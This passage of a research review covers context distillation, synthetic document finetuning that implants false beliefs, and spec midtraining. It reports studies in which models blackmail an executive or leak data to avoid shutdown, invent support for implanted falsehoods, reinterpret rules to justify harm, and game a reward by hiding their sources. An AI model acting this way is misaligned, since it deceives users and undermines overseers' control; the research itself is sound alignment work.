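Since $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, multiplying $\Delta W_x$ by $a$ gives $W(a_c - a)$, and so $(W + \Delta W_x)\,a = Wa_c$. Everything later in the layer then receives the same input as it would with the context. Many other changes to $W$ have the same effect, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

A small case with invented numbers makes this concrete:

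$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_c=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the context, the network starts from $Wa = (4, 1)$. With it, the network starts from $Wa_c = (7, 3)$. The difference is $(3, 2)$ and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is 5, so

$$\Delta W_x=\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.6\\0.8&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

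and $(W+\Delta W_x)\,a$ is $(7, 3)$, as required.

The change is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like a ROME edit. The formula is nearly the same as ROME's, with $a$ as the key and $Wa_c$ as the new value, but ROME changes the last matrix of the small network instead of the first and adds a correction to protect other facts.

Real layers also add the attention output directly to their own output, so the full theorem also requires shifting a bias vector by $a_c - a$. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two computations agreed to within about $10^{-6}$. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position, any layer and the usual arrangement of normalisation steps. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates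 in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covered models such as Gemma and Llama, which have no bias vectors to shift. In one test, Gemma 3 was prompted to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, and a copy with altered weights and no prompt produced the same words with nearly identical probabilities.

### Why prompting is still not training

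$\Delta W_x$ depends on $x$ and lasts only while the context is present, so this result doesn't show that prompting is a kind of training. Suppose another token in the same example has the vector $(1, -2)$. Multiplying it by the $\Delta W_x$ above gives $(0, 0)$, so the weight change that exactly reproduces the context's effect on the first token has no effect on this one, however much the real context would have affected it. Innocenti and Achour likewise find a different update for each position, and Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed the weights for every word of the forecast. Their procedure also begins by running the model on the full prompt to get the target activations, so it can't replace reading the prompt.

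The theorem is also too general to explain much about learning, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model.

Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence of a closer resemblance. If the context grows one token at a time, the implied weights change in steps, and each step can be written as gradient descent on some loss, though they concede that this is true of any series of additive changes. Their experiment is more informative. They took a small transformer that fits straight-line relationships and gave it the same examples either in context or as fine-tuning data. Its error fell in much the same way, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning. The similarity is real, but it concerns curve fitting, and I wouldn't expect to learn from it whether a model that has read about 450 °F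 ovens will defend the claim.

None of this rules out a fixed change to the weights that imitates a prompt well enough. Dherin and colleagues think an exact one doesn't exist in general. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best compromise. They computed the ideal change for each token in a handful of examples, then solved for the single matrix that comes closest to all of them:

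$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W(a_{c,i}-a_i)\,a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's formula again, minus the term that protects old facts.

In Gemma 3 1B, such a patch for the instruction "Multiply the numbers" worked as well as the instruction, with 100% accuracy on sets of three single-digit numbers. A patch for rewriting toxic comments reduced toxicity as much as the prompt did, though the rewrites kept slightly less of the original meaning. Patches worked less well for new facts. The team turned an invented dictionary of 32 entries into a patch, and the model looked up entries with 91% accuracy when the question used the same wording as the examples behind the patch, but 42.7% with other wordings. For a dictionary of four entries, accuracy fell only from 100% to 83.3%.

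One explanation is that an instruction requires a single thing the model can already do, whereas a dictionary holds many separate facts. Zhao and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for why fine-tuning teaches style more easily than facts. It can be only part of the explanation here, because a patch for the instruction to name a country's capital also did badly, at 47.6% against 79.0% with the prompt, even though it didn't have to supply any facts. Mazzawi and colleagues blame overfitting to the wording of the examples and think a better-tuned version would help.

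### Training a model to answer as if it had read the text

Context distillation drops the search for a formula and uses training. A copy of the model with the text in its context serves as the teacher, and a copy without the text, the student, learns to give the same answers. To measure how far apart their answers are, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ agree:

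$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the student's, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

averaged over questions $x$ about the text $c$.

A student that met this objective perfectly would behave exactly like the prompted model, and prompted models tend to abandon false facts when challenged. The student learns to back down too if the training questions include challenges; otherwise, its response to a challenge depends on how the training generalises. Distilling a cake prompt might therefore train the 450 °F claim into the weights without making the belief as deep as SDF does. The distillation studies described here score whether answers are correct, so they don't settle this question.

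The choice of questions matters a lot even when the answers are correct. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, distilled short passages into low-rank adapters for Gemma 2 2B. In their own method, a second network takes a passage as input and outputs an adapter directly, so no new adapter has to be trained for each passage. They trained this network in advance on a very large number of texts, using the distillation objective above, so that its adapters would imitate the results of distillation. The table gives results for 100 passages from a reading-comprehension test, as a share of the model's score with the passage in context.

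| How the passage reached the weights | Share of in-context score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.1 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 machine-written questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 machine-written questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |

Doc-to-LoRA scored 82.5% on the full test. The first row suggests that a small adapter has more than enough capacity to store an answer. Preparing the model for questions nobody has asked yet is harder, but the network seems to have learned to do this from training on so many texts. Charakorn and colleagues suspect it has also learned to treat every later question as being about the passage. An SDF model trained without ordinary web pages similarly brings up its implanted fact where it isn't relevant.

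### Letting the student write

In ordinary context distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write each answer $y$ without the text. The teacher, which has the text, then assigns its own probabilities at every token of that answer. The loss, averaged over the answer's tokens, is

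$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The student now comes first inside $D$. This reversed divergence penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are improbable under the teacher, and is largely unaffected by tokens that are probable only under the teacher.

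The method worked well for system prompts and for notes that a model had written about its earlier attempts at a task. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% with no prompt, 66.4% with the prompt, 71.0% after ordinary distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy version. The distilled models probably did better than the prompted one because they had practised on thousands of similar questions, so the prompt's content probably doesn't account for all of their gain. On-policy distillation also did less damage than ordinary distillation to the models' ability to follow unrelated instructions.

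A medical system prompt mostly contains instructions for using knowledge the model already has. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) tested text containing information the student model couldn't predict. The documents listed 64 keys, each with a random code. The student learned the codes much more slowly through on-policy distillation than through ordinary distillation, for two reasons.

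One is the reversed divergence. Let $q$ be the student's probability for a token and $p$ the teacher's. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to that token's score are

$$\text{ordinary: } q-p,\qquad\text{reversed: } q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}-D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})\Big].$$

The factor $q$ in front makes the reversed loss very weak for a token the student gives a low probability. Suppose the only possible answers are 350 and 450, and the student gives 450 a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The ordinary loss pushes towards 450 with a strength of 0.989, and the reversed loss with a strength of about 0.0115, 86 times weaker. The gap is larger for more surprising facts.

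The other reason is that the student writes its own practice text. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the rest of its training on that answer teaches it what to write after X. It can't learn that C follows AB until it reliably produces AB, so it has to learn the code from front to back. When the student wrote the answers, recall of codes longer than a few dozen tokens collapsed even with the ordinary divergence, but it stayed near its maximum when the teacher's text supplied the correct beginning.

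The ordering was the same for real documents. The bottom row of the table shows Cho and colleagues' results for questions about research papers, measured by a word-overlap score out of 100. The other rows show two of Ye and colleagues' results, as percentages of correct answers or games won.

| Text and model | No text | Text in context | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
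| Medical system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Advice on a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| A research paper, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 76.4 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

Cho and colleagues' remedy mixes the two methods token by token. Where the teacher and student disagree strongly, the next token comes mostly from the teacher, and training mostly uses the ordinary loss. At other tokens, training stays on-policy. This raised the score in the bottom row from 39.0 to 55.8, which is about two thirds of the way from the score without the paper to the score with the paper in context.

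SDF avoids both problems. It trains on finished documents with the ordinary next-token loss, which has the strongest effect on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and each document supplies the correct text before those tokens. This makes it well suited to training in a false claim about ovens.

### When the text comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested whether showing a student model the text again after on-policy distillation changed its accuracy. In eight of 14 combinations of model and task, it lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. If the student had absorbed the text, seeing it again should have made no difference.

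Before distillation, for instance, a medical system prompt raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 60.0% to 73.2%. Afterwards, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Adding the prompt back made the model miss 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. In one text game, the model lost 41.2% of the games it had won without the prompt, but the team played each game once per condition with some randomness in the model's choices, so some wins would have turned into losses by chance. The 15.7% is more trustworthy because the model always chose its most likely token on the medical questions. Each result comes from a single training run, though.

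Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the objective, which controls how the student behaves without the text and says nothing about how it behaves with it. They add a term that pulls the student's answers with the text towards its answers without it:

$$\beta\,D\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c,x)\big).$$

During training, this term changes only how the student answers when the text is in its context. On the medical questions, it cut the share of overturned answers from 15.7% to 1.6%, and the share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations. But the term hurts performance when the text could still help the student. In one game, a distilled student won 86.5% of the time with the advice in its context, but only 70.1% after training with the extra term.

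Having a fact in both the weights and the context also caused problems in experiments by Park, Zhang and Tanaka and by Slocum and colleagues, though perhaps for different reasons. A model that has learned a text may not be able to read it normally. The model could also satisfy the extra term by ignoring its system prompt, and it might then ignore a developer's later revisions to that prompt too.

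### One model that believes whatever a tag states

Distillation moves a text into the model's weights so that it no longer has to be in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger instead wanted to keep facts in the prompt and have the model treat them like something it learned in training. Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for every set of facts. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains a model once to believe whatever appears in a special "facts" tag in its system prompt.

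Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games. Only a specialist would catch some of them, while others are obviously false, such as "Light travels slower than sound in air". Newer Claude models then wrote about 500 documents for each fact, following the usual SDF recipe. Each training example is a tag stating one fact, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. For example, a blog post mourning Jupiter's Great Red Spot follows a tag stating that the storm has vanished. As with the "<DOCTAG>" of ordinary SDF, the tag is in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to produce it.

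Contextual shadowing is a nuisance when the aim is to store a fact, but it helps here. The tag already states the fact, so storing it in the weights does little to lower the loss. Learning a general habit of writing as if the tag were true lowers the loss across a thousand different facts. The learning rate has to be low, because at higher rates the model began to believe the training facts even when the tag was missing.

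The main training set covers 1,025 of the facts, with about 497,000 documents. Some of the documents contain true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. The set also includes about 29,000 ordinary chat examples with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. The original model wrote all the answers in these examples. Without the chat examples, the trained model drifted from its normal behaviour and started talking about the tag.

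All the tests use facts the model never saw in training. As before, an answer doesn't count as belief if the model cites the tag or prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Every fact came with 100 documents, so training on more facts also meant training on more text, but the extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the rise. In a separate test with 40 training facts, using 500 documents per fact instead of 100 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

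The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was lower but also rose with the number of training facts, from about 0.16 with 100 facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

The model often presents the tagged fact as its own memory. When the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asked how old the company is, Qwen wrote, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". When a user pointed out that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, a model from another family made up a rebranding campaign to explain the discrepancy. SDF models invent support for their implanted facts in the same way.

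On questions about consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the prompt-conditioned model came close to models that had each been trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt far more often. It also did worse on events after its training cutoff. It had no other knowledge of these events, so it tended to say where it had read about them.

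The prompt-conditioned model also gave up false facts more often than ordinary SDF models when users disputed them. After a user had disputed a tagged false fact twice, it still maintained the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Ordinary SDF models also did better on questions that assumed the true fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried something like context distillation in reverse. They trained separate SDF models to hold facts in their weights, collected those models' reasoned answers, and trained one student to give the same answers when its tag stated the fact. The student believed tagged facts almost as often as the SDF models believed theirs. But the method requires a good SDF model for every training fact, which removes much of the reason to use it.

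Prompt-conditioned SDF does less damage than ordinary SDF to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers measured the gap between the average probability that a model assigns to real things being real and the average it assigns to invented things being real. This gap was 0.94 in the original model, 0.62 after ordinary SDF and 0.84 after prompt-conditioned SDF.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

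A model that never mentions the tag could still represent its contents as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which shows what words a model's activations point towards partway through the computation. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates a matrix $J_\ell$ describing how a change in that layer's activation $h_\ell$ affects the final layer. The lens then treats $J_\ell h_\ell$ as if it were the final activation and converts it into scores for every token:

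$$\text{scores}=U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where norm is the model's last normalisation step and $U$ is the matrix it normally uses to score the next token.

The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They included Chinese equivalents, because Qwen's activations often point to those. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model reads the tag.

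| Model and claim in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, false claim | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim | 0.007 |
| SDF model, the false claim it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF model, another false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, new false claim | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, true claim | 0.010 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model doesn't distinguish a false claim in the tag from a true one. Training might have moved the representation of falsity to where the lens couldn't detect it, so the team fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same result.

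A low count is evidence that the model doesn't disbelieve the tag's contents, but weaker evidence that it believes them, because it may have stopped checking whether they are true without representing them as true. Training also had some effect on how the models treated text outside the tag. The count for false statements in a plain system prompt fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so training made the models less sensitive to falsehoods in system prompts generally.

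The count of falsity words also does not predict how often the prompt-conditioned model holds on to a fact under pressure. Across 80 facts, the correlation between the two was 0.03. This may be because the counts were so low for every fact that they varied little.

### Rewarding the model for not citing the tag

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote things like "the provided facts state that". To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model answered each question eight times, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A language model judge read each answer in full, including the reasoning, and gave it 1 if it treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or the system prompt, and 0 otherwise.

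Belief rates rose and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. On the two public datasets, they reached at least 0.74 in all three model families. But the reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so the rise is weak evidence of belief, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested on different kinds of questions from those used in training, but this helps only if the model hasn't learned a general habit of not mentioning the tag.

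Their failed attempts show how easily this can happen. An early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate rose to 0.95, but on direct questions at least 78% of the answers that expressed the belief cited the prompt. In another run, the learning rate was too high, and the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 but stopped reasoning almost entirely.

Results that the reward didn't target are a better guide, and they are mixed. The share of conversations in which the model held on to the fact rose from 47% to 55%, but its score on questions that assume the true fact fell slightly. The lens became somewhat more informative, since the model now gave up facts more often when they had more falsity words (a correlation of −0.37). I think reinforcement learning made the model slightly more robust and much less likely to mention sources.

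Model size may be a bigger obstacle. When the team applied prompt-conditioned SDF to Qwen3.6-27B, the model acted on about 90% of tagged facts, but it usually cited the prompt, acting without doing so at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to detect conflicts between tagged facts and their existing knowledge more often. It is unknown whether training on more facts can make up for this.

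They also used the method for its intended purpose, testing how a model behaves when it believes something about its own situation. In the test scenario, the model runs a company's email and learns from the inbox that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Adding a tagged fact that the deployment was real made no clear difference to how often the 27-billion-parameter model resorted to blackmail. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with the tagged fact, 13 of 120 with the same text in the plain system prompt, and 13 of 120 without the text. The model rarely said it suspected a test to begin with, so there was little suspicion to remove.

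The training changed the model's behavior much more than the tag did. The original model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one did so in 33 of 240. So anyone who uses the tag to find out what the original model would do if it held some belief is testing a model that already behaves quite differently.

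## Values stated in a prompt and values trained in

The methods used to implant a false fact, such as a wrong oven temperature, can also shape how a model behaves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI write model specs, which describe how they want their models to behave and why. (Anthropic calls its own a constitution.) A developer can put a spec in the system prompt or train the model on it. One way to train on it is midtraining, which trains the model on documents after pretraining and before it learns to chat. The evidence about facts suggests that a spec would have different effects by these two routes, so developers may not be able to choose between them on cost and convenience alone.

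### From a text to a value

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A spec affects what a model does in new situations through the conclusions the model draws from it.
2. Which conclusions a model draws from a text depends on whether the text is in its context or was in its training data.
3. So the same spec can produce different values when a developer puts it in a prompt and when a developer trains on it.

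A value here is a disposition, a tendency to choose some things over others, including in situations that nobody described in advance.

Models have to infer how a spec applies because it can't list every situation. A rule against deception may not mention a model that runs a company's email and learns from the inbox that an executive plans to replace it, so the model has to work out that the rule applies. One objection is that developers instil many values without stating them in writing, by training on examples of good answers or by rewarding such answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the training for helpful and harmless behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats with human feedback.

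Examples often fit several values, and the reasons given with them affect which one the model learns. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to act unethically in situations much like those in the test. Its rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics, and removed the prompt before training, a form of context distillation. With the best such prompt, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, so the written reasons probably explain most of the difference. This argument doesn't cover any values that come from rewards alone.

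For facts, there is good evidence that what a model can infer depends on whether the information was trained in or stated in context. Models could reverse a relation or combine two premises when the sentences were in context, but often couldn't after training on them. Current models reason in writing before they act, so they can recall a rule from training, write it down and then use it like a rule in the prompt. This probably closes much of the gap whenever the model recalls the rule. But an email about replacing the model may contain nothing that leads it to recall a rule about deception, whereas a rule in the prompt is always in its context.

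Two models can draw different conclusions from a spec without having different values, just as a judge can misread a statute without changing her morals. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence about a model's values. But if a model makes the same kind of choice across many unrelated situations, it has the corresponding value in the sense used here, even if a misreading caused it. The argument also shows only that the two routes can produce different values. Testing whether they do would require giving two copies of a model the same spec, one through training and the other in the prompt, and comparing their choices in unfamiliar situations. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, so most of the evidence comes from studies of one route at a time.

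### One set of examples, two values

Suppose a model's training examples all express tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for cheap and accessible things, for American things, or just for cream cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this ambiguity to test whether a spec can determine which value a model learns.

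In one experiment, researchers wrote two specs that contained the same cheese preferences. One spec attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to a fondness for America. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents, without the cheese conversations, generalised less well.

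This is good evidence that a spec affects a model through the conclusions the model draws from it. It doesn't show that it matters whether the spec is given in a prompt or trained in, because Li and colleagues compared two texts that were both given to the model the same way.

They also tested midtraining on a more serious problem, using a version of the company email scenario in which the model can avoid being replaced by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The training conversations were single exchanges with a user and looked nothing like the test. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

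| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training only on the documents didn't come close to the result in the bottom row. When the two were combined, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about one-fortieth as many example conversations to reach the same level. The advantage shrank when there was plenty of other training. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

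The models had to apply the spec in an unfamiliar setting, but the test presented the same kind of temptation that the spec discussed. The spec was about self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort a model's judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

Li and colleagues then used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. They took five rules and either left them bare, explained the values behind them, or broke them into more detailed rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

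Anthropic got similar results with Claude's actual constitution. Training on documents about it and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in a related test from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents also taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. They suspect that a model trained on chats may learn that the assistant tends to make up answers on the subject, rather than that the answers are true.

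### Knowing what the developers want

Documents about a spec teach a model facts, such as that Anthropic wants Claude to be honest. A model can believe this without being honest, just as an employee can know the company handbook and ignore it. For the fact to affect its behaviour, the model also has to treat itself as the Claude in the documents and tend to act the way they describe. Open Character Training raised the truth-probe scores of its characters' errors, but this is weak evidence about behaviour, because probes measure what a model represents as true rather than what it tends to do.

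Kutasov and colleagues found signs that models don't fully identify with the character they have read about. After training on the constitution, their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The released model Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. But the experimental models that knew the constitution best also did best on the blackmail test. That is encouraging, though more training documents may have improved both scores without one causing the other.

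In a June 2026 study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits. Early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Fine-tuning on chats that demonstrated the traits was more dependable, improving results on all four safety tests. Midtraining on the documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats.

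The team spent many weeks trying to get anything useful out of midtraining, which often damaged the model's general abilities. They think repetition was part of the problem. If every document describes a situation that calls for a trait and then has Gemini show it, the model can lower its loss by showing the trait all the time. The same thing can happen with chats. After training on one set that taught it to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model also did so when asked "What is 1+1?"

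In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a model that endorses a principle without acting on it. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A charter sets the criteria for choosing each crew, such as skill and how many voyages the crew has already had that year, and never mentions cost. A clerk who cares only about profit would pick the cheapest crew.

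The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit rule lead to the same choice of crew. When the two rules later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, fine-tuned with 164 of the 8,192 examples showing a clerk violating the charter to choose the cheapest crew, followed it only 13% of the time. In ordinary chat, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally.

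A 2% change in the data seems tiny next to 190 million tokens, but the other 98% gave the model no reason to prefer either rule. A Bayesian learner choosing between the two rules would calculate

$$\log\frac{P(\text{profit}\mid D)}{P(\text{charter}\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(\text{profit})}{P(\text{charter})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{profit})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{charter})},$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $y_i$ is the crew chosen in situation $x_i$. Whenever both rules pick the same crew, the term in the sum is zero. Suppose that in the other examples a profit-seeker picks the cheapest crew 95% of the time and a charter-follower does so by mistake 5% of the time. (These rates are made up.) Each example then adds $\log 19\approx 2.9$, and 164 of them add about 483. The documents would have had to make the charter $e^{483}$ times more probable than profit to withstand that.

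Neural networks don't update by this formula, but it makes the result less surprising. Midtraining makes a model initially favour one interpretation, and consistent evidence against that interpretation can overcome this preference. This is still a problem for developers, because real training data contain mistakes, and flawed scoring can reward a model for breaking a rule. The effect also occurred in the other direction, though it was weaker. Models midtrained to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after training on data in which 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

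Midtraining is supposed to affect what the model does on the job. It had stopped doing so, and the model's answers to chat questions about the charter gave no hint of this. That is true even if the model kept its values and only learned how this particular job works, as an employee might believe in the handbook and still copy what colleagues do.

### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Developers hope a spec will cover behaviour they can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models followed those five almost perfectly, even without midtraining on the charter. With midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time instead of 19%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time instead of 26%.

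Many of the midtraining documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the charter, including those two clauses. When the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank. So the models had learned part of the behaviour from demonstrations rather than by working out what the rules required.

In a second experiment, the documents described an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, "Perhaps". After fine-tuning on code that used four of the language's rules, the models followed those rules more often, but they followed four other rules, which they had only read about, less often than before.

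The method of fine-tuning also mattered. The researchers trained a Gemma 4 model with reinforcement learning instead of examples, again using situations in which both rules picked the same crew. The charter documents had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the team fine-tuned on examples, but raised it by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that they could only have learned in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. It isn't clear whether they had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. Either way, recalling a rule and writing it down didn't make the model follow it as reliably as one would expect it to follow an instruction in the prompt.

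### Why some effects last and others fade

The least encouraging result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, and another copy on the same number in which they behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

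On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies of the model differed in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and on tests of the model as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, regardless of how the fictional AIs behaved.

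A value can also fade during unrelated training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either documents or question-answer pairs. On a 26-question test, the model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on question-answer pairs scored 40%. After further training on 2,500 ordinary instruction-following examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

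The comparison favoured documents, because the document version learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-answer version from 0.19 million. The two versions later converged partly because the question-answer version improved during the unrelated training, perhaps by getting better at answering questions in general. But most of the documents' initial effect didn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents worked better when they said that AI assistants are compassionate than when they only discussed animal welfare. As with Claude's constitution, it seems to help if the model can connect the text with itself.

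The table sets these experiments side by side.

| Subject of the documents | Training afterwards | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| A spec about self-preservation, with reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Harmful actions fell to 5–7% |
| Claude's constitution, plus stories | General chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large gains, which lasted |
| Fictional AIs behaving well | Reasoning training, no safety training | Small or none on realistic tests |
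| Compassion for animals | Unrelated instructions | Advantage gone after 5,000 examples |
| The trading charter | Ambiguous examples, 2% of them against the charter | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |

The documents' effects lasted when later training was consistent with them, faded when it was neutral, and reversed when it conflicted with them. This fits the cheese experiment, in which documents worked mainly by changing how the model interpreted its examples, so they would have less effect when there are no examples to interpret.

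The content of the documents probably matters as well. The documents in OpenAI's experiment were about fictional AIs and didn't describe a spec for the model itself, but this can't fully explain the difference in results, because Anthropic's fictional stories helped. The choice of test also makes the studies look more opposed than they are. In OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario, the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the others. The disagreement is mostly about whether such gains extend to other tests, including those where a model can cheat at coding tasks or quietly break rules.

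These studies differ in too many ways, including model size and amount of text, to establish any of these explanations. It would help to train models on the same documents, follow that with supportive, neutral or opposing training, and compare the results on the same tests.

### Starting in pretraining

Another possibility is that midtraining comes too late. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested this by writing values into the pretraining data. They had a language model add short first-person comments, based on a constitution, to about 10% of the documents. A special marker before each comment identified the assistant as the speaker. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the last stage. Both then had the same chat training.

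The model trained on the comments early followed the constitution more closely. It also made safer choices in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results it discovers in a trial of a life-saving drug. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model and models trained without the comments ranked learning and creativity highest. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

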